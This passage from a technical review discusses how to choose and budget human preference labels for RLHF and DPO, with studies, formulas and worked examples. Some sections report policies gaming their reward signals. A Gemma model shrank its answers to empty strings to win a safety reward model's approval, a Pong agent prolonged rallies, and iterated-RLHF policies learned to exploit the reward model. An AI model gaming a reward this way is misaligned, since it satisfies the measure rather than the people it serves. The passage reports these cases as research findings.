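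The paper tracked one collapse with Beaver, a reward model trained for safety. Gemma-2B's average response shrank from 206 characters to zero within 500 training steps, while its win rate according to Beaver rose above 70%. Empty answers cannot be harmful, but they are also the most extreme form of narrowing, since every pair then consists of two identical blanks. The active rule may have helped by favouring prompts to which the policy still wrote varied responses. Entropy estimates add up the uncertainty over all tokens in a response, so prompts that get blank responses would rank near the bottom.

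This protection did not extend to every task. On instruction following with Skywork as annotator, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B each lost over 9 points on average under both rules. With DeBERTa as annotator, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under the active rule but gained 1.1 with random pairs. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points six times with random pairs and three times under the active rule. With so few runs, chance could easily produce that difference.

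### Where the rule had worked before

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) proposed the rule in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They reasoned that DPO makes a large correction when the policy strongly favors one response and the annotator prefers the other. They tested entropy and implicit gap, separately and together, on two models with about 800 million parameters. They used GPT-4 to label the pairs and measure the win rates.

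Choosing by implicit gap alone beat random selection on both tasks. On film reviews, its win rate after 256 labels was 82%, compared with 76% for random selection, but its lead fell to 2 points by 768 labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, its lead grew to 4 points by 512 labels. Adding entropy did not help consistently, so Muldrew and colleagues recommended leaving it out. No rule had a clear advantage in the first batch of 128. Before training starts, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every implicit gap is zero.

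In most of these experiments, the team retrained the policy from scratch on all the labels after each batch. They also ran a small online version on the film reviews, with one update per batch, and selection beat random choice there too. So online updating alone does not explain the negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

A large implicit gap is useful less often than the argument for the rule suggests. At an implicit gap of 3, a label that contradicts the policy gets a weight of 0.95 in the DPO update, but one that agrees gets only the 0.05 mentioned earlier. If the policy is wrong about 20% of such pairs, their average weight is 0.23, less than half the weight of a pair with no implicit gap. For the same feature difference, pairs with a large implicit gap produce larger updates on average than pairs with none only if the policy is wrong about more than half of them. The rule can still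 work because large implicit gaps tend to come with large feature differences, and because clear contrasts seem to suit DPO.

### The quality of the uncertainty estimate

Neither entropy nor the implicit gap measures uncertainty about what people prefer. Entropy can be high because the policy spreads its probability over twenty stories, even when there is little doubt that they are equally good. The implicit gap can be large whether there is plenty of evidence for it or almost none.

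*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* provides good evidence that estimating uncertainty matters. The best rule without an uncertainty estimate favoured responses with high predicted rewards. It beat random pairs but did much worse than double Thompson sampling, which used an ensemble of ten networks. The single network and the ensemble predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting pairs of labels jointly, which requires a model to represent how one label would change its prediction of the next. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, but only the second coin's tosses can teach us about its bias. The difference appears in pairs of tosses, which match half the time for the fair coin and two-thirds of the time, on average, for the unknown one.

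However, an ensemble does not guarantee a good estimate. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used recorded human judgements of summaries. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one whose predicted outcome varied most across an ensemble, the same measure Asghari and colleagues later used. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Thompson sampling and uncertainty sampling did not help either.

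To find out why, they replaced the human labels with those of a model whose exact preference probabilities they knew, so they could check whether the ensemble disagreed most where its predictions were worst. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three networks and reached at most 0.36 with 42. Suppose both were roughly normally distributed. At the higher correlation, picking the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 would then yield an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 if disagreement tracked error perfectly.

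Gleave and Irving suspect that their networks were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model. Asghari and colleagues also use one shared model, but add a random network to each ensemble member. Training never changes these random networks, so the members' predictions can still differ on features that the labels have not covered. This may be why the same selection rule worked for one team and not the other. The candidates could also explain the difference, since Gleave and Irving selected from existing comparisons on a single task. They note that newly written summaries might have offered more informative pairs.

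### Results with human labels

The experiment by Gleave and Irving is also one of the few to use human judgements. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports another, on control tasks instead of language. Its main experiments use a simulated annotator that always prefers the behaviour with the higher total reward. When the labels came from a crowd of people instead, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the preferences well. The paper's method assumes a single annotator, so disagreement between people may partly explain these results.

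By contrast, the greedy rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* beat random selection on recorded human judgements of language model responses. The paper uses a linear reward, for which uncertainty is much easier to calculate than for a whole network. All three experiments used existing labels on fixed pools, so none tested people's judgements of new responses from a changing policy.

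Simulated annotators may make selection look better than it would be with people. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, the simulated annotator gave the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time on average, but this noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumed. An ensemble built on the same formula may not detect pairs on which people's labels depend on response length or the order in which the responses are shown.

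### Reward models and the number of candidates

In DPO, a selected pair has to be both informative for the annotator to label and useful for training the policy. With a separate reward model, a developer can have annotators compare some pairs and train the policy on others, so labels on close calls can improve the reward model without making up most of the policy's training data. Asghari and colleagues do this by training the policy on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. Their best version without a reward model improved only somewhat on offline training. But selection can help without a reward model, since the gains in Muldrew and colleagues came from DPO.

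The number of candidates also differs between the studies. Muldrew and colleagues generated one pair for each of about 2,000 to 4,000 prompts and labelled 128 at a time, so they were selecting prompts. Asghari and colleagues never skipped a prompt, so their rule could help only where at least one of the sixteen candidates differed from the rest. A response that the policy generates 1% of the time appears in about 15% of batches of sixteen but 63% of batches of 100. The hundred candidates in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* may therefore account for some of its large saving. Another option is to change how the policy generates the candidates, as PILAF does.

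### Do stronger models need less selection?

*Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes its result to the strength of modern pretrained models, which already write good and varied candidates and may need only a little steering. But selection did help a 9-billion-parameter model in Asghari and colleagues' experiment, and that model is larger than any of the four in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, so size alone cannot explain the difference in results.

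*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compares selection rules on a weaker model, Llama3-8B, and a stronger one, Qwen3-4B. The experiments ran four rounds of DPO on mathematics and physics problems, with 300 labels per round from GPT-5, which could see the correct answers. For each problem, the COACT method samples eight responses and pairs one that reaches the most common final answer with one that reaches the least common. It sends GPT-5 the least consistent cases, along with some consistent ones that look unlike already verified problems. It accepts its own labels on the remaining consistent cases and writes new problems to train on.

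On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the five methods' final scores ranged from 34.6% to 43.6% for the weaker model but only from 93.6% to 94.8% for the stronger one. Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters more when a model has room to improve. However, the stronger model was already close to the maximum score. Compared with random selection, COACT reduced errors by about 20% for the stronger model and 14% for the weaker one. On the physics problems, the rule combining entropy with preference certainty beat random selection by 8.4 points for the stronger model and 5.3 for the weaker one. These results don't support the idea that selection generally becomes less useful as models get stronger.

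Most of COACT's advantage over random selection came from its extra training data. On GSM8K with the weaker model, the full method beat random selection by 9 points. Without the self-labelled pairs and the new problems, its lead fell to 1.8 points, and the rule combining entropy with preference certainty beat it. Exactly what that rule was is unclear, because Xu and colleagues describe preference certainty as choosing pairs with low confidence, the opposite of the original definition. All the tasks have checkable answers, so developers would seldom need human labels for them.

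### What selection costs in computing

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with the active rule, or 20.2 times as long. The extra time went into generating a pool of candidates and computing entropies and implicit gaps. That is a large increase when a reward model supplies the labels in moments.

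The 172 seconds that selection adds would hardly matter with human annotators. Gleave and Irving assume that each comparison takes five minutes, and estimate that 100,000 comparisons would take one person over four years of full-time work. At that rate, a batch of 64 comparisons takes more than five hours. If each cycle covers one such batch, avoiding a single comparison would save more human time than selection adds in computing time.

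The overhead also depends on the method. Asghari and colleagues' ensemble added well under 5% to the parameter count. Their online version with random pairs already generated sixteen responses per prompt for the policy updates, so selecting pairs required no extra candidates.

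## How should a fixed budget be spent as outputs narrow?

Selection rules determine which pairs in a batch people compare. A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how many labels to buy at each stage of training, which prompts to use them on, and whether to include responses that the current policy would rarely generate. These decisions depend on which errors in the reward would change the policy.

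### Which reward errors matter?

Suppose a reward model overrates humour, but all responses to a given prompt are equally funny. The error then raises their scores by the same amount and has no effect on training. If some responses were funnier than others, the error would push the policy towards the funnier ones.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give a formula for this. Let $h$ be the error in the estimated reward weights. A policy trained on those weights falls short of the best policy, as measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. This shortfall is the policy's regret, which differs from the regret of a dueling bandit because it concerns the final policy and not the responses people see along the way. For small errors,

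$$\text{regret}\approx\tfrac12\,h^\top G\,h,\qquad G=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\,\phi(x,y)\big]=\frac{\Sigma}{\beta}.$$

$G$ is the *policy curvature*, the covariance of the policy's responses, averaged over prompts and divided by the penalty weight $\beta$ (Du and colleagues write $\tau$). If responses vary in formality with variance 1 and in humour with variance 0.04, then at $\beta=0.1$ an error of 0.1 in the weight on formality lowers the reward by 0.05, while the same error in the weight on humour lowers it by 0.002.

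After $n$ labels, the expected regret is about $\tfrac{1}{2n}\operatorname{tr}(GM^{-1})$, where $M$ is the average information per label. Minimizing this regret is a weighted form of A-optimality. In the earlier pool of formality and humour pairs, the minimization gives the D- and G-optimal design if the policy's responses vary in the same proportions as the pairs, and the A-optimal design if a later policy varies equally in both features. Choosing between the criteria in this pool therefore means forecasting how future responses will vary. Both designs in the main comparison in Du and colleagues use the weighting, so that comparison does not test it.

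### Information and importance shrink together

A label on a random, near-tied on-policy pair carries information of about $\tfrac12\Sigma$, as derived earlier. After $n$ such labels, the covariance of the estimated weights is about $2\Sigma^{-1}/n$. Putting this into the formula for regret, with $d$ features, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]\approx\frac12\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\frac{\Sigma}{\beta}\cdot\frac{2}{n}\,\Sigma^{-1}\right)=\frac{d}{\beta n}.$$

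The covariance cancels out of the expected regret. If responses become ten times more alike, each label carries a hundredth of the information, but a given error in the weights also causes a hundredth of the regret. With 100 features, $\beta=0.1$ and 10,000 labels, the expected regret is about 0.1 units of reward, however varied the policy is. Narrowing therefore doesn't by itself make random pairs a poor way to improve the current policy.

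The result assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features, that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that there are many more labels than features. It also assumes that the compared responses vary in the same way as those the policy will later write, so later changes to the policy must be small. With 4,096 features, the formula gives a regret of 4.1 for the same budget, which is too large for an approximation that assumes small errors. The formula is more useful for comparing allocations than for predicting results.

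The pairs must also be near-ties. In the earlier example of a policy whose responses vary only in accuracy, a random pair carries 0.20 units of information at a standard deviation of 1 and 0.0049 at 0.1. The corresponding regrets are $2.5/(\beta n)$ and $1.02/(\beta n)$. Measured by regret, labels on the narrower policy are more useful because fewer of its pairs have a clear winner.

Feng and colleagues remove the near-tie condition by changing how the policy generates pairs. They prove that their sampling scheme makes the information about the reward proportional to the curvature of the true objective at the best policy. Estimates are then most precise in the directions where errors reduce that objective most, and the gap between the trained policy and the best one shrinks at the rate $d/n$.

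### When later responses vary differently

The cancellation fails if someone uses the reward on responses that vary in other ways. This could happen if the developer uses new prompts, weakens the penalty in a later round, or reuses the reward model to train another language model.

Suppose the policy's responses have variance 1 in one feature and 0.01 in another. With on-policy pairs only, the variance of the estimated weight is $2/n$ for the first feature and $200/n$ for the second. The larger error hardly matters now, because it counts for only 0.01 as much, but it counts in full in a later use where both features have variance 1. Broad pairs here are pairs of responses with variance 1 in both features. The table gives the expected regret, in units of $1/(\beta n)$, for several ways of allocating the labels.

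| How the labels are spent | Regret in current use | Regret in later use |
|---|---|---|
| All on on-policy pairs | 2.0 | 101 |
| 10% on broad near-ties | 1.1 | 10 |
| 10% on broad pairs with a reward gap of 3 | 1.5 | 38 |
| 10% on pairs that carry no information | 2.2 | 112 |

Moving a tenth of the labels to broad near-ties reduces the later regret tenfold and nearly halves the current regret. If those labels were worthless, the current regret would rise by only 11%. Spending the whole budget on broad pairs would be even better in this example.

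Broad pairs help less in practice. Very different responses often differ in quality too, which makes the label easier to predict. The third row shows how much this reduces the benefit, assuming the quality gap comes from another feature whose weight is already well known. Broad pairs also differ in many features at once, including some that no later policy will use. And people may value a feature only up to a point, so a weight estimated by comparing a curt answer with a gushing one may be wrong for two moderately warm answers.

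Some experiments on simulated robots provide evidence against using broad pairs. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) observed that methods for choosing informative comparisons often selected clips of behaviour that the robot had already abandoned. They instead drew clips at random from roughly the ten most recent attempts. Combined with two further changes to training, this outperformed, on all six locomotion tasks, two methods that selected comparisons on which reward models disagreed. Performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the robot's whole history.

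A robot's early behaviour is mostly flailing, though, while a language model's early responses are usually competent. Hu and colleagues also did not choose the older clips to be near-ties. Kaufmann and colleagues describe some contrary evidence from an experiment in which selecting by the variance of predictions worked better than selecting only by how recent the behaviour was.

### Ways to widen the pairs

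The simplest way to get more varied responses is to raise the sampling temperature $T$, which divides the raw scores for the next token by $T$ before they are converted to probabilities. If we treat the metaphor as a single choice, the policy that writes about rivers 95% of the time does so 88% of the time at $T=1.5$, and the chance that two responses differ rises from 9.5% to 22%. But a higher temperature affects every token, so it also introduces wrong words and facts. A labeller may then reject the unusual metaphor because of a mistake elsewhere in the response.

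Another option is to compare the current policy with an older checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from earlier in training. If the two sets of responses have covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ and their averages differ by $m$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\Delta^\top\big]=\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2+mm^\top.$$

If a feature's variance has fallen from 1 to 0.01, the expected squared difference between a response from the earlier model and one from the current model is at least 1.01, compared with 0.02 for an on-policy pair. Any shift in the feature's mean adds to this difference and gives information about the direction in which training has moved the responses, so these labels also test whether training improved them. If the improvement is large, however, most of the labels will be predictable.

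Responses from other models can vary even more, but a reward model could learn to recognize their style instead of their quality, as probably happened with DeltaQwen's pairs.

### PILAF's tilted policies

The sampling scheme of Feng and colleagues is called PILAF, short for policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback. It uses the implicit reward from DPO, $r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, to define two variants of the current policy:

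$$\pi^+\propto\pi\,e^{r_\theta},\qquad \pi^-\propto\pi\,e^{-r_\theta}.$$

$\pi^+$ is the policy $\pi$ moved further in the direction of training, and $\pi^-$ is the policy moved part of the way back towards the reference. For each prompt, the practical version draws both responses from $\pi$ with probability 1/2, and otherwise draws one from $\pi^+$ and one from $\pi^-$. An annotator labels the pair, and DPO updates the policy.

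The tilt compensates for the low information in lopsided pairs. Relative to two independent draws from $\pi$, the theoretical scheme scales the frequency of pairs with reward gap $g$ in proportion to $1+\cosh g$. A label on such a pair carries information proportional to $p(1-p)=1/(2+2\cosh g)$. The product of these two expressions is one half for every gap, so pairs at each gap contribute as much information as they would if all labels were equally unpredictable. This holds exactly when the implicit reward equals the true one.

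Computing whole-response probabilities under $\pi^+$ is impractical, so PILAF adjusts the probabilities one token at a time. If $k$ and $k_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the raw token scores of the policy and the reference, $\pi^+$ uses $(1+\beta)k-\beta k_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi^-$ uses $(1-\beta)k+\beta k_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If there are two possible tokens and training has raised the probability of one from 50% to 95%, then at $\beta=0.1$ that token has a probability of 96% under $\pi^+$ and 93% under $\pi^-$. These small differences can add up over a long response.

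PILAF does not restore variety that the policy has lost. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, tilting shifts the average reward up or down by $s^2$ and leaves the spread unchanged. At $s=1$, the two tilted policies' average rewards differ by 2, and PILAF lowers the regret from $2.5/(\beta n)$ with random pairs to about $1.9/(\beta n)$. At $s=0.1$, the averages differ by 0.02, and PILAF is almost the same as drawing two responses from the untilted policy.

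Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a reward model as the annotator and $\beta=0.1$. Each method collected labels for all the prompts before training on them in the iterative experiment, and collected new labels at every step in the online one. Within each experiment, every method started from the same partly trained policy. The KL columns show how far the final policy had moved from the reference, and the objective is the reward minus 0.1 times that distance.

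| Source of the two responses | Iterative: reward | KL | Objective | Online: reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

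(For the third method online, the paper prints an objective of −8.96, which does not match its own reward and KL figures.)

In the iterative experiment, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% fewer labels and less training. Staying closer to the reference model accounted for about three-quarters of its advantage over ordinary sampling in the objective in that experiment, and nearly nine-tenths in the online one. Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, compared with four times as much for picking the best and worst of eight responses.

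Pairs of one policy response and one reference response are the broadest in the table, and they led to the lowest reward in both experiments. That method also used a different loss function, so the low reward can't be attributed to the broad pairs alone.

Feng and colleagues also tested PILAF starting from a policy that had overfitted to old data. With ordinary sampling, the policy moved quickly away from the reference while its reward improved less and less. Training with PILAF was unstable at first, but the policy ended with a higher reward and much closer to the reference.

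### Labels early or late?

Under the assumptions above, early labels would be at least as useful as late ones if training only made responses more alike, because the early policy's pairs are the broad pairs of the two-feature example. But training can also introduce kinds of response that the early policy never produced. Suppose that during training the variance in politeness falls from 1 to 0.01, while the variance in detail rises from 0.01 to 1. The final policy's expected regret, again in units of $1/(\beta n)$, then depends on when the developer buys the labels.

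| Share of labels bought late | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Buying every label early is by far the worst choice, but buying them all late is still worse than buying a tenth of them at the start, when politeness is still easy to measure. The policy also needs early labels to improve at all, a benefit which the table doesn't include.

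Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that when they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

Their main method spread the labels over a declining schedule. For simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. After $T$ frames of experience, the labelling rate was then proportional to

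$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T+2{,}000{,}000},$$

so it had fallen to a half after 2 million frames and a quarter after 6 million. For Atari games, 500 of the 5,500 comparisons came at the start, and the rate then fell more slowly. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model from the beginning, with enough labels left to correct it as the agent changed.

The exact schedule may matter little. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark on simulated robots, compared a constant number of queries per session with a schedule that started at twice that number and decreased, and another that started at half and increased. With the same total number of queries and an error-free annotator, neither changing schedule did much better than the constant one in most environments.

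For language models, the best order depends on how good the policy already is. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice...?*, trained three models with two rounds of DPO. In each round, they used either on-policy pairs or pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses came from various models. A small preference model labeled all the pairs. The table shows the final length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

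| First round, second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback, UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback, on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama, the strongest model, did best with its own responses throughout. Zephyr did best with other models' responses first and its own second. Phi-2 hardly improved under any order. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model needs varied responses to learn what people like, while a better one needs high-quality responses. To separate the effects of variety and quality, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama, which were better than the UltraFeedback pairs but less varied. In the first round, these pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points,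 compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round of UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback.

They also propose a test for when to switch to on-policy pairs. For each prompt, the developer compares each of two responses from the policy with each of two from the outside dataset. The developer switches once the policy wins more than half of these comparisons. The test picked the better source for eight of the nine starting points in the table. It failed on Zephyr after a round of on-policy training, when Zephyr won 58% of comparisons but still learned more from UltraFeedback.

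Human labellers would need to make roughly 60 to 150 independent comparisons to distinguish win rates like these from 50%. A policy that preference training has already narrowed will usually pass the test, so the case for outside responses is strongest at the start.

### Batches and old labels

A budget of 10,000 labels covers 156 batches of 64 or six weekly batches of about 1,670. With smaller batches, the labels compare responses from a policy closer to the one they will train. The periodic scheme of Asghari and colleagues retrains the reward model and policy from their starting points each time, so shorter periods improve the result but require more computation. Their online scheme avoids this extra computation by only adjusting the existing models.

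How far the policy moves between batches matters, not how many labels each batch contains. A developer who can collect only a limited number of batches should therefore make the early ones small, while the policy is changing quickly, and the later ones larger.

The developer should also keep the old labels. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with 1,000 new comparisons each, using a policy with 410 million parameters and a larger reward model as the annotator. Training the reward model on the labels from every round produced the best policies. Sampling from all the rounds while keeping the training set the same size worked only slightly better than using the newest labels alone. Keeping old labels therefore seems to help mainly because it provides more training data, not because it mixes old and new labels.

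### Which prompts?

If pairs are near-ties and the responses are independent draws, four pairs on each of 2,500 prompts provide as much information on average as one pair on each of 10,000. But using 2,500 prompts covers fewer of the ways responses can differ. If a narrow policy's responses to each prompt differ in only one respect, all four labels on a prompt measure preferences about that same difference. Spreading those labels across four prompts may cover four different ones.

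*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the responses a policy generates during training. If every response takes the same amount of compute, the paper's error bound is smallest with one response per prompt. If processing the prompt takes a lot of compute, several responses per prompt are better. The best number grows as the two-thirds power of the ratio of the compute for processing the prompt to the compute for generating a response, so an eightfold increase in that ratio would raise the number fourfold.

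Labelling several pairs per prompt also saves human reading time. If a comparison takes five minutes, including one minute to read the prompt, labelling four pairs per prompt instead of one would produce about 18% more labels for the same money. That seems a small gain for covering a quarter as many prompts per label, but the gain would be larger if people had to read a long document before judging each summary.

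Skipping prompts on which all the responses agree saves labels, since on-policy pairs for those prompts carry no information. But the policy may be giving the same wrong answer every time, and the local formula would still treat the prompt as settled because the responses have no variance. Only a comparison with a response from another source could reveal the mistake, so these prompts are a good place to use labels on broad pairs.

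### When to stop

Under the local formula, adding 1,000 labels to the existing $n$ reduces the regret from $d/(\beta n)$ to $d/(\beta(n+1000))$. With 100 features and $\beta=0.1$, going from 10,000 to 11,000 labels lowers the regret from 0.100 to 0.091, whether or not the policy has narrowed. The developer can stop buying labels when the next reduction is worth less than the labels cost.

A direct test is safer than the formula, whose assumptions may be wrong. After each round, people can compare the new policy's responses with the previous policy's. With 250 comparisons, a developer can distinguish a true win rate of about 56% from an even split. Several rounds without a detectable improvement would be a reason to stop, although the developer could miss a run of small gains.

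Wolf and colleagues found that gains became small after about three rounds for most methods, but they used small models and a very weak KL penalty, so that number may not hold in other settings. When each round continued from the latest policy, some policies learned to exploit the reward model, lost most of their variety and did not recover, even with new labels. This finding is probably more general than the three-round figure. The most reliable approach was to restart each round from the original fine-tuned model, with a reward model trained on all the labels so far. If a policy's reward score keeps rising while people stop preferring its responses, the developer should restart it before buying more labels.

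### An illustration with 10,000 labels

The following allocation is an untested illustration. It assumes four rounds of policy training and a separate reward model that trains on all the labels collected so far.

| Stage | Labels | What people compare |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | The starting policy's responses with another model's |
| Round 1 | 2,800 | Two responses from the starting policy, one pair per prompt |
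| Rounds 2 to 4, on-policy | 1,800 per round | Two responses from the current policy |
| Rounds 2 to 4, broad | 200 per round | Very different responses with similar predicted rewards |
| After each round | 250 per round | The new policy's responses with the previous policy's |

If the other model's responses win clearly in the first 200 comparisons, the developer can use them in round 1, as Zephyr's results suggest. In later rounds, the developer can use a selection rule to choose half of the on-policy pairs and draw the other half at random to guard against bias. The broad pairs can come from older checkpoints or other models, and should cover prompts on which the policy always gives the same answer.

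Suppose that in the two-feature example both features have variance 1 under the starting policy, and the variance of the second falls to 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 in rounds 2, 3 and 4. Apart from the 1,200 labels for tests and checks, there are 8,800 labels to spend. In a later use where both features have variance 1, this allocation has about a thirtieth of the regret that would result from spending all 8,800 on the final policy. Nearly all of that improvement comes from round 1. Replacing the 600 broad pairs with on-policy ones would raise the regret by only 13%.

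The broad pairs matter more if the early labels go out of date, for example because training has changed the features. If the round 1 labels became useless, replacing the broad pairs with on-policy ones would nearly triple the regret.

The exact budget split may not need much tuning. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studied a related choice, how to divide an annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A wide range of splits came within 2% to 10% of the best result, and the range was wider for larger models. Splits that worked on small models also worked on large ones, so a developer could test several on a small model before paying for labels on a large one.

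## How much robustness does adaptive selection cost?

When pairs are drawn at random, ordinary confidence intervals are valid, some labelling errors cancel out, pairs that nobody can judge are not overrepresented, and the resulting data suits almost any model that a developer later trains on it. Adaptive selection loses some of each advantage. None of the studies cited here measured these losses as a model's outputs converged, so their size has to be estimated from fixed sets of responses, other tasks and arithmetic.

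### Confidence intervals after adaptive selection

A standard confidence interval for a reward gap assumes that earlier labels had no influence on which pairs people compared. Suppose a developer labels each pair twice, stops if the two labels agree, and collects two more if they don't. On exactly tied pairs, this takes three labels on average, and half of the pairs end with a unanimous verdict. If every pair got three labels, only a quarter would be unanimous. The rule stops early on tied pairs whose first two labels agree by chance, so tied pairs look lopsided more often than a standard interval allows for.

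The design algorithm in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* needs a second set of labels to obtain a strict guarantee. Within each round, the algorithm fixes the pairs before any labels arrive, so the interval is valid for that round's labels alone, but not for the labels from all rounds together, because earlier labels influenced the later pairs. After the last round, the algorithm therefore collects a fresh label for every label from those rounds and fits the final reward to the fresh labels only.

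This doubles the number of labels needed for the rounds but not for the warm-up that precedes them. If the warm-up takes 2,000 labels and the rounds take 4,000, the total rises from 6,000 to 10,000. A developer limited to the original 6,000 would have to halve the rounds, which would make the standard errors of the final fit about 1.4 times as large.

Doubling the number of labels matters little when selection saves many of them, but selection saves fewer when the policy is narrow. In the earlier example where half of the pairs were close calls, the greedy rule only halved the number of labels, so buying them twice would cancel the saving.

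Zhao and Jun's method needs fresh labels because their bound does not allow adaptive choices. A bound that did would remove this need, but its intervals would usually be wider. A developer can also avoid collecting fresh labels by choosing every pair from its features before any labels arrive, as Mukherjee and colleagues do. The greedy rule did well in experiments, but it does not collect fresh labels, so Zhao and Jun's bound does not guarantee its intervals.

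A developer who wants good estimates and doesn't need intervals may not mind adaptive selection. If the model of preferences is exactly right, the likelihood of the recorded labels is the same whether or not earlier labels guided the choice of pairs. David MacKay used this argument in 1992 to dismiss worries about selection. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, object that the argument assumes a correct model.

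### Errors that no longer cancel

Adaptive selection can bias the fitted weights when the preference model is wrong, because the model's errors may cancel only across a random mix of pairs.

Suppose a language-model judge supplies the labels and adds 0.2 to the log odds of the longer response, while people are indifferent to both length and formality. Every pair differs in formality by 1, and the reward model has a weight for formality but none for length. The more formal response is longer in half of the pairs, where it wins 5 percentage points too often, and shorter in the other half, where it wins 5 points too rarely. Across random pairs, these errors cancel, so the fitted weight on formality is correctly zero.

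If a selection rule draws 80% of its pairs from the first kind, the average error is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03. The more formal response now wins 53% of the time, and the fitted weight on formality rises to 0.12.

Du and colleagues give the general formula. Let $\delta$ be the judge's probability of preferring the first response minus people's, and let $\omega$ be how often the rule selects a pair relative to random sampling. The average product of error and feature difference is then

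$$b_{\text{selected}}=b_{\text{random}}+\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[(\omega-1)\,\delta\,\Delta\big].$$

In the example, $\omega$ is 1.6 for the first kind of pair and 0.4 for the second, so the last term is 0.03. Dividing that term by the information per label, which is 0.25 for these near-ties, gives the error of 0.12 in the weight.

The regret formula from the previous section converts this into lost reward. If random on-policy pairs differ in formality by 1, the policy's variance in formality is one half, and the error lowers reward by about 0.036 units at $\beta=0.1$. Sampling noise in 100 weights lowers reward by about 0.1 after 10,000 labels, but this loss shrinks as labels accumulate, whereas the bias remains. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) notes that judging more examples with a biased judge only refines the biased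 estimate.

The effect of narrowing depends on whether the labelling errors shrink too. If the differences in formality between responses shrink tenfold but the responses still differ in length, the judge's errors stay at 5 points. The error in the weight then grows from 0.12 to 1.2, but the policy's variance in formality falls a hundredfold, so the loss stays at 0.036. If the labelling errors shrank in proportion to the differences in formality, the loss would fall a hundredfold.

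Checking the judge on random pairs beforehand does not rule out the problem. If a judge is calibrated, then across all the pairs where it gives the first response, for example, a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer that response 70% of the time. Du and colleagues point out that calibration depends on the mixture of pairs in the check, and that selection changes the mixture.

The same formula applies when people supply the labels and the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, for example because preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, tested adaptive selection in that situation, where the task is to learn which of several language models is best for each kind of prompt. Their rule draws each pair of models with probability proportional to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$,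 which favours closely matched pairs.

If no set of rewards reproduces people's preferences, the best-fitting rewards depend on how much weight each pair gets. Roy and colleagues fix these weights in advance, so the selection rule cannot change which rewards are being estimated, and they correct the estimates for each pair's chance of selection. They simulated three options whose winning probabilities did not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Each run had 1,000 comparisons, the first 100 chosen at random. Their adaptive rule still led to better choices than uniform selection with the same estimator. Several other rules, including double Thompson sampling, sometimes did worse than uniform selection even when the Bradley-Terry model was correct.

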